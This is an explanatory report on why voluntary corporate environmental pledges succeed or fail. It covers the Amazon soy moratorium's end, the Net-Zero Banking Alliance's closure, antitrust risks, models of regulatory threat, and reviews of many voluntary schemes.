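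Some parties to this debate have a stake in the answer. WWF's Swiss branch funded the 2026 study, and WWF-Brazil took part in the court case over the pact in support of it. The farm lobby gave the court a study that denied any effect on deforestation, but experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil criticised its methods as flawed. The fall in direct clearing for soy is well documented, while the 35 percent estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the pact.

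The pact was cheap to keep, which probably helped as much as its coverage did. Farmers had cleared at least 9.7 million hectares of suitable land in the Amazon before the 2008 cutoff, so traders could buy more soy every year without more forest being cleared. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the pact and in nearby areas outside it. Soy production in the Amazon grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to UC Santa Barbara.

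### Why the traders left

Farmers' groups objected that the pact was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets an Amazon landowner clear 20 percent of a property. The traders refused soy from any land cleared after the cut-off date, even if the clearing was legal. The cost fell on a limited group. Rausch and colleagues estimate that farmers had legally cleared only about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land since 2008, mostly on properties that don't grow soy. But the farmers' allies were powerful in the state legislatures.

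In 2024, Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy state, passed a law ending tax incentives for companies in the pact from 1 January 2026. The state grew about 51 million tonnes of soy in 2025, more than Argentina, according to Reuters' *Soy Trading Firms To Abandon Amazon Protection Pact In Brazil*. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws.

In August 2025, CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a cartel case against two trade associations and 30 exporters. It ordered the group behind the pact to stop collecting and sharing data on soy sales and to stop its audits, without which nobody could have enforced the pact. The companies faced fines of up to 20 percent of a year's turnover. On appeal, CADE's tribunal postponed the order until 1 January 2026, the day the Mato Grosso tax law was due to take effect. Before then, a Supreme Court justice suspended all court and administrative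 cases about the pact, including the cartel case, but the tax law went ahead.

On 5 January 2026 the governor of Mato Grosso announced that major traders and Abiove, their main association, were leaving Brazil's soy moratorium. Abiove's members include ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus. Abiove noted that any company could stay in the pact and give up the tax breaks. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that by July the pact's website listed no signatories.

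The cartel case was on hold when the traders left, so the tax law was probably the more immediate cause. It also explains why the pact failed despite its wide coverage. Wide coverage protects a company from rivals that bear none of the cost, but under the Mato Grosso law, any trader that left would pay less tax than those that stayed. The law put the traders back in the position of Companies A and B, with a reward for whichever moved first.

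On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the state tax laws were constitutional. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, reported that Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described it as abandoned. Rausch and colleagues expect its end to cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take about half that amount.

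Many of the traders still have their own policies against deforestation. These are likely to achieve less, even if every company keeps its word, because farmers can sell to another trader if one turns them away. Careful traders could buy only soy from old fields while their rivals bought the rest, and farmers would clear as much forest as before.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks had a much looser pact. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance arm, with 43 founding banks. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and set their own targets for 2030 or sooner. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero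 Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

Coverage of 40 percent leaves borrowers plenty of choice. An oil company that one bank turns down can go to another bank or sell bonds, so a member that refused a loan would lose the fees without necessarily preventing any drilling. The alliance had no clause tying one bank's duties to what the others did, and any bank could leave at any time.

Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The other five of the six largest American banks had left by 7 January 2025, and four of Canada's largest left ten days later. Banks feared antitrust lawsuits, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025), and the new administration was hostile to climate policy. Few banks explained their reasons publicly, so it is hard to separate the legal risk from the political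 one. Lost lending business is a less likely cause, because the banks left soon after the election and nothing comparable had changed in the loan market.

In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align with 1.5°C and gave banks more flexibility in setting targets. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. On 27 August the alliance asked its members to vote on ending membership altogether, according to UNEP FI (2025). On 3 October it announced that it would close immediately and leave its guidance online for any bank to use.

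Some banks kept their climate targets without the alliance. HSBC kept its aim of net zero by 2050, and Singapore's three big banks, which were still members when the alliance ended, said they would continue with their plans. But within three months of leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its targets for the emissions it finances. All the banks lost the common rules that let outsiders compare them.

### Strict pledges and broad ones

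The alliance loosened its rules to keep its members, and the Ellen MacArthur Foundation simplified its reporting rules to attract more companies to its plastics pledge. Both expected strict rules to deter companies, which fits the rule of thumb because a stricter pledge raises C.

It isn't always obvious whether a strict pledge with few members will cut more than a weaker one with many. If companies with 20 percent of an industry's emissions cut them by 40 percent, the industry's emissions fall by 8 percent. If companies with 90 percent of emissions cut them by 10 percent, the total falls by 9 percent. If the strict pledge also shifts a tenth of its members' output to outsiders that made no cuts, the industry's emissions fall by only 7.2 percent.

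*Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021) combines the results of 127 studies covering 23 programmes to see how strictness affects who joins. It defines strict programmes as those with rigorous, enforceable standards. A study of a single programme can't answer the question, because all its members face the same rules.

Highly visible and profitable companies were more inclined to join strict programmes, perhaps because they have more reputation to gain and more money to spend. Strictness discouraged companies that already had experience with other voluntary programmes or with quality-management standards. They may have felt that another certificate would add little. It also discouraged companies under stronger informal pressure, which comes from social expectations rather than legal requirements. A company that mainly wants to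 quiet its critics may look for the cheapest programme that does so.

These findings cover which companies join a pledge, not whether they keep it. They suggest a selection effect: a strict pledge tends to attract the companies that need it least, while a lax one attracts more of the others but requires little of them.

Gibbs and colleagues' explanation for the soy pact's success suggests why it could be both strict and broad. There were few buyers, and they controlled much of the farmers' finance as well as their sales. The rule was simple, and one monitoring system served everyone, so no trader had to pay for its own. Banks have thousands of competitors, and the emissions behind a loan are much harder to measure than a field of soy. Most industries probably resemble banking more than they resemble the soy trade.

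### When a joint pledge looks like a cartel

A small group of dominant companies that agree on terms and share data can make a pledge work, but it can also fix prices, so such groups tend to raise concerns under competition law. In the soy case, the CADE commissioner who handled the appeal argued that rivals can harm competition by exchanging information about suppliers and sales volumes, even if they never discuss prices. In Brau and Carraro's model, an agreement with a compulsory minimum cut raises companies' profits under some conditions, because it leads them to hold back production as a cartel would.

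Companies have also colluded to do less for the environment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

Joint pledges can also cost shoppers more than they think the improvement is worth. Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers planned to stop selling the cheapest chicken and replace it with a better-treated "Chicken of Tomorrow". The Dutch competition authority objected in 2015, estimating that the plan would add €1.46 to the cost of a kilogram, while shoppers valued the improvements at only €0.82. Supermarkets then raised their standards separately, and in 2020 the authority reported that welfare standards for the chicken on sale had surpassed those in the joint plan. The companies did not need to bind one another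 to make these improvements, though pressure from campaigners may have contributed.

American officials have used competition law against climate alliances since at least 2022, when 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their membership of the banking alliance. In 2023 a similar group wrote to members of the equivalent alliance for insurers. Many insurers left within weeks, and the alliance closed the following year. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the firms had used their shares in coal companies to cut coal output and raise prices, and cited the firms' membership of climate groups as evidence. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

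Such a case can break up an alliance before any court decides whether the alliance is illegal. Here the legal risk comes from keeping the pledge, so in the rule of thumb it adds to C instead of L. A bank that gains little from membership may leave to avoid a small chance of a very large bill.

Regulators can remove some of this risk by granting exemptions. European Union law allows agreements that restrict competition if they bring benefits that consumers share, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Under guidelines from 2023, the Commission is unlikely to object to a joint sustainability standard if it meets several conditions. Any company must be free to join and to do more than the standard requires, and the standard must either cause no significant rise in prices or cover no more than 20 percent of the market. A pledge that covers more of the market can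 therefore qualify only if it does not raise prices significantly. The soy pact might have met this condition in Europe, because Rausch and colleagues found no effect on what farmers earned.

Britain's competition authority went further the same year. When it weighs a climate agreement, it counts the benefits to all British consumers, including those who don't buy the product, and it has promised not to fine companies that discuss their plans with it openly in advance. In the United States, the Department of Justice can tell companies beforehand whether it intends to challenge a plan.

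These exemptions apply only within the jurisdiction of the authority that grants them. A European approval doesn't protect a bank from a lawsuit in Texas, and a letter from the Department of Justice doesn't bind the state attorneys general. They can also come after a pact has lost all its members, as happened with the soy pact. CADE closed its cartel case in August 2026, after the Supreme Court had upheld the pact, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

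## The threat of regulation

Mato Grosso's tax law punished traders for staying in the soy pact. More often, governments threaten to pass a new law if an industry refuses to make a pledge or breaks one. In the rule of thumb, such a threat adds to L, the legal loss from breaking a pledge. It also affects how much companies pledge.

### How much a company will promise to avoid a law

In the model by Segerson and Miceli, a company can accept a voluntary target or refuse it and risk a law. The company accepts if the target costs no more than it expects to lose by refusing. If v is the voluntary cut in pollution, m is the cut the law would require, and q is the chance that the law passes, the company accepts when

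C(v) ≤ q × C(m)

C(v) and C(m) are the costs of making each cut. The right-hand side is the expected cost of refusing, because the company pays C(m) if the law passes and nothing if it doesn't.

Suppose a law would make a factory cut its pollution by 40 percent, at a cost of $2 million per percentage point, or $80 million in total. If the law has an even chance of passing, the expected cost of refusing a voluntary target is $40 million, so the factory will accept a target of up to 20 percent. If the chance halves to a quarter, the expected cost falls to $20 million, and the largest target the factory will accept also halves, to 10 percent.

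The target falls by exactly half only because every percentage point costs the same. The first cuts are usually the cheapest, so the last column of the table assumes that a cut of v percent costs 0.05 × v² million dollars. A 40 percent cut still costs $80 million.

| Chance of a law | Expected cost of refusing | Largest cut accepted, constant costs | Largest cut accepted, rising costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
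| 100 percent | $80 million | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | $40 million | 20 percent | 28 percent |
| 25 percent | $20 million | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | $8 million | 4 percent | 13 percent |

When each further cut costs more than the last, both sides can prefer an agreement to a fight. An even chance of a 40 percent cut averages 20 percent, but the factory would accept a certain cut of up to 28 percent to avoid the risk of having to make the most expensive cuts. The regulator can get more than the average without having to push a bill through. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) proves that an acceptable agreement always exists in its version of the model. Bargaining then decides where in the acceptable range the target falls, so even a credible threat can produce a weak target.

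A voluntary target may also be cheaper to meet than a law because the company can choose its own methods. If that saves a fifth of the cost, the factory with constant costs would accept a 25 percent cut at an even chance of a law, and the full 40 percent once the chance reached 80 percent. Segerson and Miceli similarly concluded that if legislation is likely enough, cuts can reach the best level for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

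The condition describes signing, and most such models assume that companies that sign then comply. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) drops that assumption. In its model, signatories pay an independent enforcer to monitor and penalise them. This expense prevents some agreements from forming, but those that do form have more members. The arrangement is more efficient than an emissions tax only if the enforcer can monitor companies much better than the government can, or punish them more heavily.

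If no one enforces a pledge, the threat of regulation has to continue after the company signs it. If the factory signs up to 20 percent and legislators then lose interest, so that the chance of a law falls to a quarter, it would drop the pledge rather than spend more than $20 million to keep it.

### Four pledges under four threats

The table compares four government requests to industry. The British request has two rows because a tax covered soft drinks while a voluntary programme covered food.

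| Case | Target | Threat | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PFOA, United States | 95 percent cut by 2010, then work towards elimination by 2015 | The agency was already using its legal powers against the industry | All eight companies said they met the goals |
| New cars, European Union | Average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008 | A proposal for a law if the industry missed its target | About 154 grams in 2008 |
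| Sugar in food, United Kingdom | 20 percent cut by 2020 | Unspecified "other levers" | 3.5 percent cut |
| Sugar in soft drinks, United Kingdom | No pledge, but lower tax below set sugar levels | A tax announced two years ahead | About 46 percent cut by 2020 |
| Farm antibiotics, United States | No growth-promotion uses on labels after 2016 | Slow legal proceedings against each drug | All 26 companies complied |

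PFOA is a long-lasting chemical that manufacturers used to make Teflon and similar coatings. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet*, the agency asked eight companies in January 2006 to cut PFOA in their emissions and products, and all eight had signed up by 1 March. They knew the agency was serious, because it had been negotiating enforceable agreements to supply missing data since 2003, according to the EPA's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* page. A timeline by the campaign group EWG, *For 20-plus years, EPA has failed to regulate ‘forever chemicals’*, records that in 2005 the agency fined DuPont $10.25 million for failing to report a substantial health risk from PFOA. The settlement came in December, weeks before the programme began.

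According to the final company reports, published by the EPA (2017), 3M's Dyneon had met the goals by 2008, BASF by 2012, Clariant by 2013 and DuPont by 2014. Companies may have had less success with the interim 2010 goal, as Thomasnet's *Voluntary Effort Makes Progress in Reducing LCPFCs, PFOA* named only four that had met it.

The companies reported their own results and gave the detailed figures to the agency in confidence. They also measured their cuts from 2000 or the nearest year with data, so the results included cuts made before the programme began. Government blood surveys provide an independent check. The typical level of PFOA in Americans' blood fell from about 5.2 micrograms per litre in 1999–2000 to about 1.4 in 2017–18, though part of that fall also came before 2006.

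The pledge left gaps that its signers could not close. Dean, Adejumo and Caiati warned that the phase-out of PFOA and a related chemical led companies to introduce many substitutes whose toxicity the public and health researchers don't know. PFOA production also continued outside the pledge. In 2022 the EPA discovered that a company was creating PFOA when it treated plastic containers with fluorine. The company treated about 200 million containers a year, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *PEER Files IQA Request to Correct EPA Claim That PFOA Has Been Phased Out* (2025). The EPA ordered it to stop, but a federal appeals court threw out the order in 2024 because the agency had used its power over new uses, and the company had been treating containers this way for decades.

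The European car pledge had a weaker threat behind it. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average CO2 emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 in 2008. Japanese and Korean makers promised the same for 2009. The EU had wanted 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The European Commission said it would propose a law if the European makers failed, but member states and the European Parliament would still have had to pass it. The pledge also bound the association as a whole, so no carmaker had its own target to miss, just as no chocolate company did.

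The industry delivered about 70 percent of the promised cut. In 2009 the EU passed its law, which set an industry-wide average of 130 grams and gave each manufacturer its own limit based on the weight of its cars. The limits applied in full from 2015, when a company 5 grams over its limit owed €235 for every car it sold, or €235 million on a million cars. The official average fell to about 120 grams by 2015, twice as fast per year as it had fallen under the pledge.

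Part of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in official tests in 2001 and about 40 percent more in 2015. By that estimate, official emissions fell by about 30 percent over those years, while emissions on the road fell by only about 10 percent. The law gave carmakers a stronger reason both to cut emissions and to exploit the test.

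Britain is a closer comparison, because its government tried to reduce sugar in two ways at about the same time. Public Health England, a government agency, asked food companies to cut the sugar in products such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate by 20 percent between 2015 and 2020. They cut it by 3.5 percent. Sugar fell by about 15 percent in breakfast cereals and 13 percent in yogurts, but hardly changed in chocolate.

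The government announced a levy on soft drinks in 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. The rate was 24 pence a litre for drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 18 pence for those with 5 to 8 grams, with no charge below that. Many manufacturers changed their recipes before the levy began. The average sugar content of the drinks it covered, weighted by sales, fell by about 46 percent between 2015 and 2020.

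The comparison exaggerates the effect of the tax, because manufacturers can replace the sugar in a drink with a sweetener, whereas sugar also gives a chocolate bar its bulk. Milk drinks are a fairer test. The levy exempted them, but the Treasury said it would review the exemption, and manufacturers cut the sugar in them by about 30 percent under the voluntary programme. In 2025 the government decided to tax sugary milk drinks anyway, starting in 2028.

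The American antibiotics request succeeded with a weaker threat. In December 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked drug makers to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics for farm animals within three years. It also asked them to put the remaining uses in feed and water under a vet's supervision. The FDA could have withdrawn its approval of those uses, but only through hearings on each drug. It had proposed such a withdrawal for penicillin and tetracyclines in 1977 but never finished the process.

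Companies gave up little by accepting the request. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and advocacy organisation, found that farmers could still put about a quarter of the affected products in feed or water to prevent disease, at growth-promotion doses and with no time limit. The change was also hard to reverse. Once a company removed the growth claim from a feed drug's label, farmers could no longer legally use the drug for growth. Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell from about 9.7 million kilograms in 2015 to 5.6 million in 2017. Some of the fall probably came from chicken producers' own pledges, such as Tyson's. Sales have risen since 2017 but remain below the 2015 peak.

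With so few cases, the effects of cost and regulatory threat are hard to separate. The antibiotics request could succeed under a weak threat because complying cost little. The car and sugar pledges asked for expensive changes, and the threats behind them were too distant or vague to justify the expense.

### Signing under pressure

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best when a strong regulatory threat accompanies them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found a more complicated relationship in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the EPA that they would look for their own violations and report them in return for lower penalties, and the study examined whether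 these plants then improved their compliance.

Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and less likely if they had signed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst at the plants regulators had most reason to worry about.

This result is consistent with the threat model, because the model predicts who signs, while Short and Toffel measured what signers did afterwards. A threat persuades reluctant companies to sign, and they are less likely to follow through. Suppose 30 of 100 plants would sign without a threat and 27 of them would follow through. If a threat brings in 40 more and half of those follow through, the follow-through rate drops from 90 to 67 percent, but the number of plants that keep their promise rises from 27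 to 47. The same selection effect could explain why companies in countries with a carbon price met their 2020 climate targets less often.

Short and Toffel prefer the explanation that an explicit threat can undermine a company's sense that it ought to obey the law, so that managers treat the pledge as a way to get the regulator to leave them alone. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a manager's reluctance doesn't appear in inspection records. Either would make a threat less useful for getting companies to keep a pledge than for getting them to sign it.

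The inspection result fits the rule of thumb more directly because inspections continue after a company signs and raise p, the chance of being caught. A threat made before signing may lapse once the company signs. Monitoring competitors also helps, because a company loses less business by complying if its rivals must comply too. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

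### Whose threats companies believe

A threat works only if companies think the government can carry it out. Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, compared the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. They argued that a government has to convince companies both that it will regulate if the industry breaks the agreement and that it won't change the rules if the industry keeps it. Without the second assurance, a company could pay for cleaner equipment and then face a law that required something else.

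A US president who threatens a new law may be unable to deliver it, because Congress writes the laws and the opposing party often controls Congress. The EPA also can't promise companies much flexibility, because Congress sets detailed rules and citizens can sue the agency for relaxing them. Delmas and Terlaak found about 40 voluntary agreements in the United States but only one major negotiated agreement, Project XL, which let companies choose their own methods in return for better environmental results. Companies also have trouble making joint promises. In 1994 the EPA and paint manufacturers began negotiating an agreement on paint fumes, but the manufacturers were too different from one another to agree on a target.

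European governments found it easier to commit:

- In Germany, which had about 90 voluntary agreements, the government usually had a parliamentary majority behind it, and citizens had little scope to challenge agreements in court. Strong trade associations could also negotiate for their members.
- The Netherlands had over 100 agreements. Parliament approved the national plan behind the binding contracts, and environmental groups took part in the negotiations, which gave them less reason to sue later.
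- France had about 20. The government could rely on parliament, and officials had close ties to the managers of large companies.

German industry's pledge to save energy shows the risk of relying on credibility alone. Delmas and Terlaak acknowledge that most of the targets were undemanding and that outsiders had no part in setting them. When the 1995 agreement was made, the government signaled that it would not impose an energy tax, but a new government introduced one in 1999, with reduced rates for manufacturers.

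The PFOA programme shows that an American threat of regulation can work when it doesn't depend on Congress, since the EPA already had the power to fine DuPont and demand data. The EPA's position was weaker in the container case, where a court ruled that the power it had relied on did not apply.

### Pledges that weaken the case for a law

A pledge made under threat of regulation can also make that regulation less likely. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this with survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They varied what participants read about companies' voluntary environmental efforts and asked about support for government regulation. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company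 in the industry had joined.

Wide coverage therefore has the drawback of doing the most to persuade people that a law is unnecessary. The experiments measured responses to described situations, and officials facing real lobbying or a real scandal may react differently. Still, officials and activists responded in the same direction as ordinary survey respondents, and they are harder to dismiss as uninformed.

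Fleckinger and Glachant show how a company could use this effect deliberately. The factory with rising costs would accept a 28 percent target if a law had a 50 percent chance of passing. If it first cut its pollution by 10 percent on its own, for $5 million, the regulator would have less to gain from a law and would campaign less hard for it. The chance of a law would fall to 25 percent. Refusing an agreement would then cost the factory $80 million if a law passed and only the $5 million already spent if it didn't, or about $24 million on average. The largest target it would accept would fall to 22 percent.

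In their model, such early cuts leave society worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, but better off if the regulator can only legislate, because the cuts remain even when the bill fails. If the regulator can change how strict a law is but not how likely it is to pass, early cuts do not affect welfare.

Other evidence suggests that a pledge can prepare the way for a law. Delmas and Terlaak describe French agreements as pilot projects that the government later turned into regulations. In one, carmakers and trade associations agreed on targets for dealing with scrapped cars, and an EU directive on the same subject followed in 2000. The carmakers' CO2 pledge led the EU to collect yearly emissions figures for new cars, which gave it a basis for the 2009 law.

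After 3M voluntarily phased out PFOS, a chemical related to PFOA, between 2000 and 2002, the EPA required anyone to notify it before making any of 75 related chemicals, with a few narrow exceptions. The EPA's *Risk Management for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFASs) under TSCA* (2017) describes the rule. The agency adopted a similar rule for PFOA and related chemicals in 2020. A rule like this is easier to adopt once the main producers have left the market, and it stops newcomers from taking their place.

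Companies that have already paid for a change may want their rivals to pay too. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the aluminium maker Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from 1990 levels, then testified for a mandatory climate law. Alcoa wanted the law to count past reductions when the government handed out emissions permits, which would have rewarded it for moving early.

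How the government uses a pledge probably determines whether it delays a law or helps prepare one. A pledge with public results and a review date gives legislators evidence if it fails. The carmakers' pledge had both and still postponed binding limits for about a decade.

### Laws that already apply

A company that breaks a pledge can also face laws written for other purposes. Bédat (2025) examines several of these in *Legal Accountability for Corporate Targets on Environmental and Social Impacts*, including consumer protection, securities regulation and directors' duties to shareholders. Bédat concludes that corporate commitments remain largely unenforceable and proposes a legal route to change that.

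Consumer and securities law mostly punish misleading statements, and a broken promise isn't necessarily misleading. A company that meant to cut its emissions by 2030 and later changed its mind may not have misled anyone when it made the promise. American securities law also protects many forecasts if the company warns investors of the risks. False statements about the present are easier to punish. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Keurig $1.5 million because the company told investors that tests showed its coffee pods could be recycled, without disclosing that two large recycling companies had said they didn't intend to accept them.

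A company faces less legal risk if it never mentions a problem than if it promises to solve it. In 2018, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that California law required the chocolate maker Mars to disclose on its wrappers that its cocoa might have been produced with child labour.

Lawsuits can make pledges vaguer. In 2024 New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS over its claim that it would reach net zero by 2040, arguing that the company had no workable plan. JBS settled in 2025 for $1.1 million and agreed to describe net zero as a goal instead of a pledge.

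## What comparisons across many pledges show

A single pledge can fail for reasons specific to it, as the soy pact did when a state government withdrew tax breaks from its members, so researchers have compared dozens of schemes at a time. Most conclude that voluntary schemes achieve little unless backed by a law or the threat of one. But these comparisons provide weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of schemes, because the studies have large gaps in their data and often cover the same few programmes.

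### Scoring 161 schemes

The broadest comparison is *Using regulation as a last resort?*, which McCarthy and Morling wrote in 2015 for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. They searched the web for voluntary schemes of every kind, from advertising codes to recycling agreements, and found enough information to score 161. More than half came from the European Union. Schemes could score 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three questions.

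| Question | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achievement: what share of its targets did the scheme meet, or what share of members complied? | 50 percent or less | 51 to 75 percent | Over 75 percent |
| Uptake: what share of the relevant companies joined? | 50 percent or less | 51 to 75 percent | Over 75 percent |
| Ambition: how far did the targets go? | No further than business as usual, or too little for the policy goal | Beyond business as usual, or close to the policy goal | Far beyond business as usual, or in line with the policy goal |

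McCarthy and Morling then multiplied the scores, so a zero on any question gave a scheme zero overall. If half the companies in an industry join a scheme to cut emissions by 20 percent, and four fifths of the members meet that target, the industry's emissions fall by only 8 percent.

Of the 161 schemes, 82 percent scored zero on at least one question. Among schemes with achievement data, 64 percent scored zero on achievement, the closest measure of follow-through. The corresponding figures were 57 percent for uptake and 78 percent for ambition.

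A pledge can have high compliance but little effect. The International Food and Beverage Alliance, a group of multinational food companies, promised to limit advertising to children, and its monitors found that members complied more than 90 percent of the time. Children still saw almost as many advertisements for unhealthy food. Many food companies had never joined, and pledges of this kind typically counted a programme as children's television only if at least 35 to 50 percent of its audience was under 12.

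McCarthy and Morling could score 91 percent of the schemes on achievement, but only 52 percent on uptake and 30 percent on ambition. Schemes scored on fewer questions had fewer chances to get a zero. Of the schemes with one score, 76 percent got a zero, compared with 86 percent of those with two or three. Only about 26 schemes had all three scores, and all but one of those got at least one zero. The 82 percent figure is therefore probably too low by the charity's own standard.

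That standard is harsh, however. A scheme that signs up half an industry gets the same zero as one that signs up a twentieth. A scheme can also make a difference and still score zero on ambition because its target fell short of the government's goal. McCarthy and Morling took their information from press releases, newspapers, progress reports and academic papers, and did not formally rate the quality of each source. Industry's own reports probably flattered some schemes, while newspapers are more likely to cover failures.

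The charity also had an interest in the result, since it campaigns for environmental law and its report attacked the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. Any bias would probably show up in the ambition scores, which were the most open to judgement. But most schemes also scored zero on achievement and uptake, where the thresholds leave less room for opinion. Environmental schemes, which most concerned the charity, did better on achievement than the rest, with 53 percent scoring zero compared with 88 percent of the others.

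The most useful result on the six features is that schemes with a regulatory backstop tended to perform better. McCarthy and Morling found evidence that 39 percent of the schemes, or about 63, had one, meaning that a related law or tax supported the scheme or the government had threatened to regulate. Of these, 34 percent scored medium or high on every question with available data, compared with 8 percent of the other 98. Schemes backed only by a threat did as well on average as schemes with a law or tax already in place.

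The 98 schemes counted as having no backstop may include some that had one nobody recorded. Suppose 30 of them had an unrecorded backstop and none of the 30 did well. The success rate with a backstop would fall from 34 to about 23 percent, and the rate without one would rise from 8 to 12 percent. The gap would shrink by more than half but not disappear. McCarthy and Morling call the result indicative only.

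Schemes with higher uptake also tended to achieve more of their targets, though the correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 is a perfect match) and covered only 71 schemes. This may be because companies keep promises more readily when their rivals have made them too, but easy targets would also attract more members and be met more often.

### Reviews of earlier studies

In *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2013) reviewed 47 studies of 36 agreements and concluded that agreements work best with substantial sanctions, or with credible monitoring and publicity. They called this conclusion tentative because of the volume and quality of the evidence, and warned that researchers may have evaluated some agreements only because those had worked particularly well or badly. England's Department of Health sponsored the review as part of a project to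 plan how to evaluate its Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, in which food and drink companies made voluntary promises.

Some of the failures they describe had little to do with whether members wanted to comply:

- In an Italian environmental agreement that local trade associations signed, only 22 percent of the member businesses had heard of it.
- A British agreement on alcohol labels aimed to cover 50 percent of labels and reached 15 percent, mainly because some large producers stayed out.
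- After tobacco companies in South Africa agreed to stop advertising on television, they advertised much more on radio and sponsored sporting events, some of which were on television.

Bryden and colleagues also noticed that some of the most effective agreements were barely voluntary, since companies faced heavy penalties for staying out or missing their targets.

Two other reviews reached similar conclusions about environmental schemes. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) found that regulation usually has a strong positive effect on companies' environmental performance, while voluntary pressures are unlikely to improve it significantly on their own. Coglianese and Nash found that when programmes had a detectable effect, it was usually small. Companies in Climate Wise, an American energy-saving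 programme, changed their behaviour for one or two years at most. Companies in a US Department of Energy registry reported cuts in greenhouse gases while their emissions rose, because the rules let them choose what to report.

The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on many of the same studies. Several of them cover the 33/50 programme, for example.

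In 2008, the American researchers Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine earlier studies with data on more than 30,000 companies. According to EPOnline's *Study*, a trade-press article, companies outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7 percent better than participants on measures such as pollution and recycling. When programmes let members monitor themselves, non-members did 24 percent better.

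The gap between 7.7 and 24 percent suggests that outside checks help, and Darnall blamed free-riding on the lack of them. But programmes with outside checks also differ from the others in other ways. The programmes EPOnline names include ISO 14001, which has compulsory audits, and Responsible Care, which had none until 2005. If the nine studies relied mainly on those two, the gap mostly reflects the difference between them, which may come from the kind of plant each attracted.

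A newer analysis with far more data, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and rated how rigorous each programme's rules were. Participants in the more rigorous programmes improved more, both environmentally and financially. Qianhui Li's University of Arizona dissertation, *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment* (2021), similarly found that differences in programme design can explain why twenty years of studies disagreed about whether such programmes work.

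### Following through on paper

These reviews mostly measure whether a scheme changed anything. *Do Firms Follow through on Environmental Commitments?* (Hardcopf, Linderman and Shah, 2024) tests more directly whether companies keep their promises. It covers 442 American manufacturers that could have promised to use fewer resources or release fewer pollutants, and finds that companies generally follow through. This does not necessarily contradict the charity's 64 percent failure rate, because the two studies measured different things.

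Hardcopf and his co-authors counted how many of 50 environmental practices each company had adopted. They treated an increase in that number in the year of the promise, or the year after, as follow-through. One of the practices listed in *Do Firms Follow through on Environmental Commitments?* is having a policy to reduce emissions. More than half of the questions are about what a company reports, describes or claims to do. A company that promised to cut its emissions and then published an emissions policy would count as following through, even if its emissions rose. The study is good evidence that most promises lead to some activity, but it can't show whether the companies reached their goals.

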